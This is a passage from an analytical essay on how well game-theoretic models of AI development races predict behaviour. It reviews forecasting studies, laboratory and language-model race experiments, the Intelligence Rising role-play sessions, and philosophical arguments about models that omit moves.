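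This theory is better suited to repeated dealings between AI developers, such as inspections or successive model releases, than to a final race to superintelligence, which may happen only once. Schipper also assumes that players know their own payoffs by the end of each round. He admits that this may be implausible in some settings and mentions Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays without immediately realising that they were harmful. A developer that finds a new way to train its models could easily not know at first whether the method is harmful.

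Heifetz and colleagues doubt that equilibrium is the right idea for games in which players discover moves. Players can reach an equilibrium by settling into a habit or making an agreement, but a discovery is a surprise that may disrupt the habit or the agreement. They prefer to rule out only the strategies that a player couldn't justify by reasoning about what the others are doing. This can leave several outcomes possible, as it does when Ben hasn't heard of the Mozart concert.

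### What the modeller still has to know

The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory assumes the players know every possibility and so eliminates surprise, which he considered the most powerful element in war. Schipper quotes the complaint and offers games with unawareness as an answer. These games do answer it, because a modeller can use them to show how one developer might surprise another and how the other might behave afterwards.

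The 2021 critic was worried about the modeller's ignorance, which is a different problem from the players' ignorance. Halpern and Rêgo's tree of the real game shows what an "omniscient modeler" would see. It contains no virtual moves, because such a modeller already knows every real move. Schipper's players discover moves from a list that he wrote in advance, so the agent's extra option surprises the employer but not Schipper. Someone modelling an AI race has to think of a move before putting it into any player's tree.

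A modeller could use the idea of a virtual move and give the laggard in Armstrong's race an extra option labelled "something else". The test for an added move then shows how valuable this option would have to be to change the prediction, but the modeller can only guess whether the laggard has an option that valuable.

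## How well game theory has predicted real behaviour

A prediction from a game model can fail because people don't play the equilibrium of the game they are in. They may miscalculate, copy one another or care about fairness. It can also fail because the modeller left out a move, a player or part of a payoff. Anyone who had used a basic Prisoner's Dilemma to predict an all-out race was wrong when Anthropic delayed its pretraining in 2026, but they couldn't tell from the delay alone which mistake they had made. A better theory of how people choose would improve predictions when players miss the equilibrium, but not when the model omits a move.

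### Game theorists against role-players

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) asked 21 game theorists to predict how six real disputes had ended. In one, nurses were threatening to strike over pay, and in another, artists had occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. University students answered the same questions. Some used unaided judgement, while others answered after role-playing the dispute, a method Green calls simulated interaction. According to *Role Play Works*, each forecaster picked the most likely decision from a list. Green (2004) extended the comparison to eight disputes in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, the working paper for a study published in 2005.

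| Share of forecasts that were correct | Game theorists | Unaided students | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five disputes, 2002** | 28% | 27% | 61% |
| **Eight disputes, 2004** | 31% | 32% | 62% |

The top row leaves out the sixth dispute in the 2002 study, in which the parties did not interact. Over all six, the game theorists beat the unaided students, so nearly all of their advantage came from that dispute. According to *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a commentary by the forecasting scholar J. Scott Armstrong (not Stuart Armstrong of the 2013 race model), picking at random would have done about as well as the game theorists on the other five.

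The journal that published the 2002 study also printed several commentaries on whether the comparison was fair. *Assessing Game Theory* argues that the study's biases favoured game theory, so role-playing's true advantage is probably larger than measured. But J. Scott Armstrong, who wrote it, was not neutral, as he had promoted role-playing as a forecasting method for years.

A more damaging objection is that Green tested game theorists and not game theory. A page of prose about a nurses' dispute doesn't specify a game, so someone has to decide who the players are, what they can do and how much they want each result. Two experts can decide these things differently and reach opposite forecasts from the same theory. A consultant with a real client would also interview the parties before building a model. *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002) replies that none of the concerns threatens his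 conclusion and that the relative accuracy of game theory is legitimate to study. This reply seems right for advice about AI, because the people who build race models also work mostly from public descriptions and know even less about the payoffs than Green's experts did.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Green collected 102 forecasts from game theorists, 357 from unaided students and 105 from role-players, but they all concern the same eight disputes. A different eight might have given quite different figures, although luck alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 30 percentage points. Five of the eight disputes also came from earlier research, so the two rows of the table are not independent tests.

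The list of answers also protected the game theorists from the worst effect of omitting a move, since anyone who had forgotten that the nurses might strike could see it on the list. They still did no better than chance, so forgetting outcomes can't have been their main problem. They could still have omitted moves along the way, such as an insulting first offer that makes the other side less willing to compromise. Role-players encounter such moves without having to think of them beforehand, which may be why they did better.

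*Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) also supports role-playing. It reports that across five actual situations, 56% of 143 role-playing predictions were correct, compared with 16% of 172 predictions by unaided experts. According to the paper, the method works best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. A years-long contest among several AI companies and governments fits those conditions less well.

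### Compromise formulas in the European Union

Green's game theorists had to guess what the parties wanted. *The European Union Decides* (2006), the largest test of bargaining models on real decisions, avoided this problem by asking insiders. Robert Thomson and colleagues interviewed experts about 162 disputed issues in 66 proposed European laws. For each issue, the experts placed the positions of each government, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, and estimated how much each cared about it. Several teams then used these numbers to forecast the outcomes with their own models.

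The simplest serious competitor was a weighted average. Multiply each party's influence by how much it cares, and use the result as the weight of its position. Suppose that one government wants 0 and has a weight of 9, a second wants 40 and has a weight of 3, and a third wants 100 and has a weight of 4. The forecast is

(9 × 0 + 3 × 40 + 4 × 100) / (9 + 3 + 4) = 32.5.

The more detailed game models followed the legal procedure, specifying who may propose a law, who may amend it and how many votes it needs, then working backwards from the last vote to find the equilibrium. The weighted average did at least as well as any of the game models, and clearly better than those built on formal procedure. Governments in the Council tend to look for terms that nearly everyone can accept, even when the rules would let a majority outvote the rest, so they mostly did not bargain in the way that models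 based on the voting rules assumed.

Including a move that negotiators really make, even a common one, doesn't necessarily improve a model's forecasts. Governments trade concessions, giving way on an issue they care little about in return for support on another. Some models in the project included such exchanges, but they didn't forecast better than the plain average. This may be because a modeller who adds a move must also guess who will use it and when.

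The result counts only partly against game theory, because the weighted average has a basis in it. Christopher Achen, who compared the models for the project, showed that the average is close to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard solution from the theory of bargaining, when failing to agree would be very bad for all the parties. The average does not, however, need a list of moves. The test also has a weakness, because experts often gave their interviews after the decision, when knowing the outcome could have affected their memory of who had wanted what.

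### A claimed accuracy of 90%

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote the 2026 model of AI firms) has made forecasts for governments and companies since the early 1980s. His method starts with experts estimating each party's position on a scale, its influence and how much it cares about the issue, which are much the same numbers the European test used. A computer program then simulates rounds of bargaining in which the parties challenge one another, compromise or give in, until further argument is no longer worth the effort.

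He and his admirers often say that the forecasts are right about 90% of the time. The figure comes largely from Stanley Feder, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, which used a version of the model called Policon. In a comparison written for the agency and later declassified, Feder reported that its traditional analyses also scored well on accuracy, but that the model was more precise, hitting the bull's-eye about twice as often. If analysts without the model were also usually right, many of the questions can't have been very hard.

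Outsiders can't check the 90% figure because most of the forecasts were secret or belonged to paying clients, and no public list gives all of them with their dates, exact wording and results. A reader therefore can't tell how many failures went unmentioned or who decided that a forecast was close enough to count as correct. Some forecasts were public. In 1984, for example, Bueno de Mesquita published an analysis of Iran that picked out Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as the likely leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini, and they did take over when Khomeini died in 1989. A few remembered successes, even impressive ones like this, don't establish a success rate.

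It is also unclear how much the game model adds to the accuracy of these forecasts. Experts' estimates of where every party stands already supply much of the information needed, and a weighted average of those estimates might predict outcomes as well as the simulated bargaining. The European project tested this with a version of Bueno de Mesquita's approach, which did not beat the average. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), he ran a redesigned model on the European data and found that it outperformed its competitors in most tests. The outcomes were public by then, so this was a weaker test than a forecast made in advance. Jason Scholz and two colleagues had to reconstruct parts of the older method for *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011) because the published descriptions were incomplete.

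This kind of model could plausibly forecast how long a pause in AI development governments would accept, because the parties' positions can be placed on a line from shortest to longest. It cannot represent actions that aren't positions on that line, so it would still predict a pause length in months if one government responded to the negotiations by sabotaging another's data centres.

### When everyone knows the rules

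Laboratory experiments leave little doubt about which game people are playing. The experimenter chooses the players, limits their moves and pays them according to a published table, so an error in the list of moves can't explain why people depart from the equilibrium.

*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, describes an experiment in which two players each name an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two amounts, and the player who named the higher amount also pays the other a bonus. Each player gains by going slightly below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 180, whatever the size of the bonus. When the bonus was 180 cents, about 80% of people chose amounts at or near the bottom. When it was 5 cents, about 80% chose amounts near the top. The same prediction was therefore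 accurate for the large bonus and badly wrong for the small one.

Behavioural game theory tries to explain such results with more realistic players. One common idea is that people choose better moves more often, but not always. In the usual version, the probability of choosing a move is proportional to e^(λ*u*), where *u* is its expected payoff and λ measures how sensitive people are to differences in payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Unsafe pays exactly 1 more than Safe whatever the rival does. The predicted probability of Unsafe is therefore

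1 / (1 + e^(−λ)).

This gives a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when λ is 0, about 73% when λ is 1 and 95% when λ is 3, whereas the Nash equilibrium gives 100%. The model's prediction depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, the equilibrium would stay the same, but people with a λ of 1 would choose Unsafe almost every time.

Another idea is that people reason only a step or two ahead. In an experiment by Rosemarie Nagel, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everybody to say 0. A player who expects the others to guess at random will say about 33, and one who expects everyone else to say 33 will say 22. Nagel's players averaged about 37 on their first attempt, and their guesses fell when they played again.

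James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared models of this sort on the results of many published experiments and found that Nash equilibrium predicted people's first attempts badly. The best model they tried combined limited reasoning with noisy choices. Machine learning has since improved the forecasts. For *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (2019), Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang trained an algorithm on past experiments and looked for games where it succeeded and existing theories failed. The comparison led them to a small change that improved the best theory. Fudenberg later co-wrote the two models of AI firms that pause or pace. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025), Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 90,000 human decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated games. It predicted people's choices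 better than the leading theories did, and it helped the researchers show that people reason less well about their opponents when the table of payoffs is more complicated.

Equilibrium predictions are more accurate when players are experienced. Several studies of professional football found that penalty takers and goalkeepers choose left and right in roughly the equilibrium proportions. But these players have practised the same simple game hundreds of times, and the heads of AI companies will have no practice at a race to superintelligence.

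None of this work helps with omitted moves. The formula above gives every listed move some chance, even a foolish one, but gives none to a move the modeller left out. The neural network learned from tens of thousands of choices in games with complete tables, and nobody has such a table for the AI industry.

### People in a laboratory AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han studied the AI race in an online experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they were level.

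Unsafe also paid more in every round. If both companies chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, it earned 2.4 and its rival earned 0.6. At the end of the race, a company that had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned, while a company that had lost the race kept its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

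Start with companies that make the same choice in every round. Their expected earnings, with *r* as the maximum risk, are:

| This company | Rival | Expected earnings | *r* = 10% | *r* = 60% | *r* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 121.6(1 − *r*) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 68(1 − *r*) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
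| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Joint safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk *r* is at least about 51.5% (59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *r*)), and joint recklessness is an equilibrium when *r* is at most about 92.1% (68(1 − *r*) ≥ 5.4). Both are equilibria between these thresholds, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Theory therefore predicts recklessness in the 10% group but allows either outcome in the other two. Recklessness isn't a problem in the 10% group, since two reckless companies expect to earn slightly more there than two careful ones.

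These thresholds hold only if companies can't respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also considered players who start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy their rival's previous move. Always Safe is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A rival can play Unsafe once and Safe from then on, finish half a step ahead and win almost without risk. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, the payoffs imply that this earns about 97 units on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. With the copiers included, the equilibrium is almost entirely Unsafe at 10% and 60%, and Safe at 90%.

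Both analyses used the same rules and moves in each round. The prediction changed because the first analysis left out strategies that respond to the rival. So when an experiment fixes the list of moves, a theorist can still consider too few strategies. Even the second analysis included only four, and it left out an obvious one, which is to take risks only when behind.

The table below compares the longer version's predictions with what people did from the second round on. It uses Pham and colleagues' later recalculation of the predictions, which are for a population of players who tend to copy successful strategies.

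| Maximum risk | Predicted share of Unsafe choices | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

People were less reckless than predicted in the first two groups and far more reckless in the third. The predicted switch between 60% and 90% did not happen. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the results more closely by assuming that players imitate success only weakly and often change strategy at random, but they chose those settings to fit the results, so the match is not a successful prediction.

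The researchers registered two hypotheses in advance, and neither held up. They had expected less recklessness at 90% than at 60%, and expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict their behaviour. They added the 10% group only after the early results surprised them. Their positive findings come from searching the data afterwards. The most convincing is that people reciprocated. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high after a rival had chosen it.

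The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The race models predict that players who fall behind will take risks, and these data support that prediction weakly at best.

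The experiment also differed greatly from the AI industry. The prize was £2, a setback hurt only the company that caused it, and nobody could lobby, spy or stop. It did cleanly test whether people play the equilibrium of a small race game, and they mostly did not.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included both of the original researchers repeated the race with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). In the first five rounds, humans had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano was very close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of choices looked different. When the team grouped all the races into eleven typical patterns of play, humans showed all eleven, while most of the models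 kept to a few.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it also played Safe at the middle level. If so, it didn't follow the equilibrium there, and each copy earned 59 units instead of the roughly 27 it would have earned in equilibrium. A model playing against itself has good reason to expect its opponent to make the same choice, but a company facing a real rival does not.

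Such results are hard to interpret because a model can give a valid answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The researchers did not run this test on the seven main models, and the larger ones might do much better.

The wording of the instructions also strongly affected the models' choices. Telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly cautious, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the human players, risk tolerance had almost no relation to their choices. Someone who used language models in place of executives in a race simulation could therefore get nearly any result by rewriting a sentence about the executives' character.

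### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, can attempt almost anything, whereas players in laboratory games choose from a fixed list. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, usually American and Chinese. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among projects and takes up to two other actions, which it describes in its own words and may keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

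Players regularly used moves that standard race models leave out:

| Move | How it appeared in the sessions | Race models described above that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing AI models or research secrets | One of the most common events in all the games | None |
| Attacking the leader to stop it | In quite a few games, by the team in second place | Root's game, as sabotage |
| Breaking an agreement in secret | Common in the few games that reached an agreement | RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* and Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden progress |
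| Nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it | Mostly late in the game, and more easily in China | None |
| Seizing Taiwan's chip factories | In about a third of the most recent games | None |

Players also bribed a rival's employees, poached researchers and offered to build autonomous weapons in return for government resources. In a few games they used nuclear weapons. A modeller could estimate what any of these actions would be worth to a real company or government, then check whether the equilibrium still holds with that action included. It doesn't matter much here whether the players were realistic overall, because a move only has to be available and attractive to upset a prediction.

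The sessions are much weaker evidence of how often anyone would really make these moves. The three people who ran them had also helped design the game and write the paper, and they relied heavily on memory. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, according to a preprint of the same paper (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). At least 39 games had some participants with expert knowledge of AI, which helps with realism, but all five conference sessions took place within the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. The rules also prompt some of the moves. Teams have a score for "cyber power", so it isn't surprising that they hack one another. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each of them privately whether it wants to cheat, and at least one team usually does.

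There is also no score for accuracy like the ones in Green's studies, because most of the events that the players acted out haven't happened. One pattern allows a rough comparison. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that no team delayed the deployment of its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Real companies have been somewhat more patient. Anthropic held back Mythos for months in 2026, and OpenAI paused work on Astra for several weeks before releasing it. But these systems are much less powerful than the ones at the end of the game, so the companies had less to lose by waiting. Some teams in the game also agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had built human-level AI, and those games often ended better.

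The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to unsettle the players, and were later uncomfortable to find that the faster pace was closer to what happened. Their list of players was less accurate. The companies in the game were giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, and start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks. The designers had included Microsoft mainly because of its investment in OpenAI and had assumed that the partnership would last. Players could try almost anything, but no team represented OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that made most of the important moves of 2026.

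## Does doubt about game models count against all forecasting?

In the 2021 dispute, one reader thought a single missing move could make a game model fail, and another replied that doubt of this kind would leave people unable to guess anything about the future. The sceptical argument is easier to judge in steps:

1. Leaving out one real move can ruin a game model's prediction.
2. No modeller can list every move open to the real players.
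3. Nobody can tell beforehand which missing moves matter.
4. Therefore, no game model gives reliable insight into what real players will do.

The "proves too much" reply restates the argument against game models with "factor" in place of "move" and "forecast" in place of "game model". In this version, one overlooked factor can ruin any forecast, nobody can list all the factors, and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter, so no forecast is reliable. But some forecasts are reliable. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without tracking every asteroid, and insurers estimate next year's road accidents without knowing who will drive while tired. The restated argument therefore has either a false premise or a conclusion that doesn't follow.

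However, this reply doesn't show where the original argument goes wrong. The argument could still hold if omitting moves harms game models' predictions more than omitting factors harms other forecasts.

### What is wrong with the sceptical argument

The main gap in the argument is the step from "missing moves can ruin a prediction" to "the models are unreliable". All three premises would be true even if missing moves spoiled only one prediction in twenty, and the predictions could then still be right up to 95% of the time. The premises would also be true if missing moves spoiled nine predictions in ten, which would make the models nearly worthless. The sceptic therefore has to add that missing moves often spoil predictions, and the only way to check that is to count how often they do.

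Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, so they know how often their forecasts go wrong even when they don't know which neglected factor was responsible. Nobody has a comparable record for predictions about AI races. The reply therefore defeats the argument against all forecasting, but it doesn't show that race models are reliable.

One missing move can ruin a prediction, but some predictions are harder to ruin than others. With a 20% probability of doom and perfect verification, adding a conditional pause to the August 2026 game undermined the prediction that both sides would build. A vaguer prediction, that neither side will pause while the other builds, holds in every equilibrium, with or without the extra move.

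A modeller also can't list every move, even when a contest has strict written rules. The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz studied an American auction of radio licences, held in 1996 and 1997, whose rules specified exactly which bids were allowed. Two companies, US West and McLeod, were competing for the licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which the government had numbered 378. US West then bid against McLeod for two licences in Iowa with amounts ending in 378. McLeod seems to have understood this as a threat, and stopped bidding for Rochester. The rules allowed all of these bids, but the auctioneer hadn't planned for bidders to use them to send messages.

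The premise that nobody can tell beforehand which omissions matter is too strong. The 2021 critic quickly named several that might. A modeller can also find out which predictions a missing move could most easily upset, without naming the move. In Armstrong's race, for example, the more enmity there is, the less an action outside the model has to be worth to upset the prediction. But nobody can identify *all* the missing moves that matter, especially those nobody has thought of.

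### How accurate human forecasters have been

The reply also depends on some forecasts succeeding, and eclipses are an easy case. Forecasts about people and governments have a more mixed record.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. Forecasters did much better in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, where most questions concerned events less than a year ahead. The best volunteers, whom Tetlock and his colleagues called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead.

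Some long-range forecasts succeed when the subject changes slowly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

AI has surprised forecasters over much shorter periods. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts how well AI systems would do on several tests. Its 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. The superforecasters had put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical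 Olympiad by 2025 at about 2%, and the experts at about 9%. In July 2025, two companies announced that their systems had reached it.

People can forecast human affairs, mostly when the questions are precise, the outcomes are known soon and someone checks the forecasts for accuracy. A prediction about how several AI companies and governments will behave over the next five years has few of these advantages, whether or not it comes from a game model.

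### Is game theory a special case?

To the objection that this argument would count against all forecasting, the 2021 critic replied that game theory in particular is brittle. At least three reasons support that view.

A small change in payoffs can switch a player's best reply. In the earlier example from Armstrong's race, where the laggard gets 0.2 by racing, an outside action worth 0.19 leaves the predicted equilibrium intact, but one worth 0.21 eliminates it. Nobody can estimate the value of a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign that precisely.

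The jump comes partly from the assumption that players never choose a slightly worse move. Suppose the laggard chooses between racing and the outside action with some noise, using the formula from behavioural game theory with a sensitivity (λ) of 10. It then takes the outside action 47.5% of the time when the action is worth 0.19, and 52.5% of the time when it is worth 0.21. The prediction no longer jumps, but it is wrong in both cases if the modeller leaves the action out. Noisy choice therefore makes a model less sensitive to errors in the payoffs, but means that more omissions matter.

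Another reason is that opponents look for the moves a forecaster has missed. The political scientist William Riker wrote *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) about this. He invented the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by changing the situation in which other people choose, often by introducing a new option or issue. People who are about to lose under the present options have the strongest motive to do this.

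One of Riker's cases was a 1956 bill to give federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed an amendment that would deny the money to segregated schools. In Riker's account, most members preferred the original bill to no bill. But some Republicans who wanted no bill voted for the amendment because they knew it would make southern Democrats vote against the amended bill. The amendment passed, and the amended bill lost by 224 votes to 194. A forecaster who had considered only "bill" and "no bill" would have expected the bill to pass. Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) disputes Riker's reading of this vote and of several of his other cases.

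If Riker is right about the general pattern, omitting moves from a game model is worse than omitting factors from a weather forecast, because players search for the moves that would upset the predicted result. But modellers can also use the pattern to predict that a player who does badly in the equilibrium will probably look for a way to avoid that outcome.

The last reason is that a race to superintelligence may happen only once, so modellers get little feedback. When a weather model omits something important, its makers can study the resulting errors and correct them, but a race model could have an equally important omission for years without anyone noticing.

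Of these problems, only the tendency of best replies to jump is a fault of game theory as a method. Clever opponents and a lack of feedback would make an AI race hard to predict by any method, including history or intuition. The critic's best evidence against the method itself comes from Green's studies, in which role-players forecast the same disputes about twice as accurately as game theorists did. Both groups faced the same opponents and the same lack of feedback, so their methods probably explain much of the gap.

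### When no useful prediction is available

The critic's other defence was that useful predictions might not exist. This is a poor defence of an argument against all forecasting, since we know that some forecasts are useful, but it is a good one if the argument covers only AI races. An opponent could then reduce the argument to absurdity only by showing that somebody can predict AI races, which is the point in dispute.

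Other sciences have such limits and are still respected. *Why Model?* (Epstein 2008), a lecture in defence of modelling, gives the example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but doesn't let anyone predict when and where they will happen.

The critic made forecasts too, about how a leader who couldn't see its rivals would behave and how much enmity spying would cause. If such forecasts are impossible, the critic's forecasts fail along with GAA's. Otherwise, the critic needs a reason to think informal forecasts are better than those from a game model.

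### Unwritten models omit moves too

When people ask Epstein why anyone would build a model, he likes to answer, "You are a modeler." He argues in his lecture that we can choose only whether to write our models down, because anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic will unfold is already using one. An unwritten model has hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency.

An informal model of an AI race also omits moves. For instance, the critic predicts that a leader who knows little about its rival's progress would skimp on safety, without considering that the leader could invite an inspector, share results with the rival or pay for better intelligence about it.

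According to Epstein, writing a model down lets other people repeat the results, compare them with data and vary the assumptions to find out which ones matter. For example, the critic in the 2021 thread could say what was missing from the race models because the models' moves were written down. Finding the omissions in somebody's general feeling that secrecy is good would have taken much longer.

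This doesn't show that written models predict better. An unwritten model can be more flexible. Someone who hears that one company has sued another will take it into account immediately, while a written model needs a new move and new payoffs. People may also leave out of a written model a move they know about, because it makes the mathematics difficult. And a guess can seem more reliable than it is when it's written as an equation. Green's game theorists did no better than students using unaided judgement, which is what we would expect if these drawbacks roughly cancel the benefits of writing a model down.

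Epstein's case for modelling doesn't depend on prediction, which is one of 17 purposes he mentions. The others include explaining events, suggesting what data to collect and showing which uncertainties matter most. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) objects that he gives prediction too small a part in judging explanations, contrary to centuries of scientific practice. The objection has some force for race models, because a model that explains reckless development by the fear of falling behind ought to predict at least that people who fall behind take more risks. The laboratory race supported that prediction only weakly. But a model can pass such a test without being able to predict when a particular company will pause.

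### Small errors in nonlinear models

Climate scientists and philosophers have had a similar argument about models that are almost right. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argued that even a tiny error in the structure of a nonlinear model, in which effects are not proportional to causes, can make its probabilities useless for decisions.

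Their example is a pond full of fish. Let *r* be the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice forecaster believes that next week's density will be

4*r*(1 − *r*).

The true rule is 90% this formula and 10% a slightly different one. The apprentice's forecast for the following week is never off by more than 0.005. He knows he can't measure the fish density exactly, so he starts with 1,024 possible densities and calculates what happens to each.

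After four weeks, the apprentice's probabilities still look much like those from the true rule, but by eight weeks the two sets hardly overlap. He then thinks the actual outcome is very unlikely and expects things that won't happen. Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation from 2,048 random starting points. The apprentice's eight-week probabilities were about right in only a quarter of the cases and seriously misleading in almost half.

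The apprentice opens a casino and sets odds using his four-week forecasts, which look quite accurate. Nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each. They know no more about the fish than he does, and each bets a tenth of their money on outcomes whose odds fall within a certain range. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times what they started with. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and tried all 2,048 starting points, it usually went bankrupt within a few rounds and never lasted more than about 40.

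A small error in a model can ruin its forecasts. Philosophers call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error about the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless. A forecaster with a perfect model can deal with the butterfly effect by giving probabilities instead of a single answer. Frigg and colleagues argue that no equally good remedy exists for a wrong model. Averaging over all possible models won't work, because nobody can say what the full set contains. The 2021 critic could make the same objection to averaging over all possible lists of moves.

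Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg replied in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) that small changes to a model's structure can have large effects but usually don't, so people should judge models case by case. Frigg and Smith rejected these criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022). They restated their claim to say that if a model is structurally unstable, meaning that a slight change to its equations can greatly change its behaviour, then errors in its structure limit what it can forecast. This conditional claim is easier to defend than the 2014 paper's claim that the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model.

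Some of the disagreement may come from loose language. *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that people use "hawkmoth effect" broadly for the combined impact of structural error and instability on decisions. Much of the rest is about the burden of proof. Frigg and colleagues think modellers should have to show that a model is stable before using it for prediction. They grant that nobody has rigorously proved that probability forecasts generally drift apart in this way, but think existing mathematical results make it plausible.

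The pond example doesn't transfer directly to game models. The apprentice's error grows because each week's result becomes the starting point for the next, while the teams in Armstrong's race choose only once. A game model fails when adding a move changes a player's best reply. This is sometimes easier to check for than instability in a climate model, because a modeller can add a suspected move to a small game and solve it again. That is a reason to judge game models case by case, at least for moves that somebody has thought of.

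The casino's losses are more relevant. They came mainly from outcomes that the apprentice wrongly thought were very unlikely, because he offered the longest odds on those. A game model assigns zero probability to an omitted move, so a casino that took the model literally would offer unlimited odds against it.

Even so, Frigg and colleagues don't want people to discard imperfect models. They think a wrong model can help people understand how something works, though it can be dangerous as a source of exact probabilities. In their example, the casino survived when the apprentice treated every outcome as having at least a 20% chance, and he could still safely predict that the density would stay between 0 and 1.

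### Theories that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a comparable argument about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than the rivals they have considered. This leads them to the true theory only if it is among those they considered. Stanford argued that it often hasn't been, because scientists repeatedly failed to think of later theories that would have fitted the evidence they already had.

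One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He assumed that the parent's body must produce the material that shapes the child's. According to Stanford, he never considered that parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same inherited material.

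An equilibrium prediction also depends on a list, since a best reply is only the best of the moves the modeller has included. But Stanford's doubt doesn't apply to all reasoning from a list. He limits it to fundamental theories about things that are hard to observe, and supports it with a history of failures in that kind of science. He doesn't object to ruling out alternatives one by one when people have good reason to think they have listed them all, as a mechanic may do with a car that won't start.

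A sceptic about game models could follow his example by collecting past predictions and counting how many failed because the model left out a move. Existing studies of game theory's accuracy count wrong forecasts without separating missing moves from wrong payoffs or players who miscalculated. Until somebody does the count, the claim that missing moves often matter is plausible but unproven.

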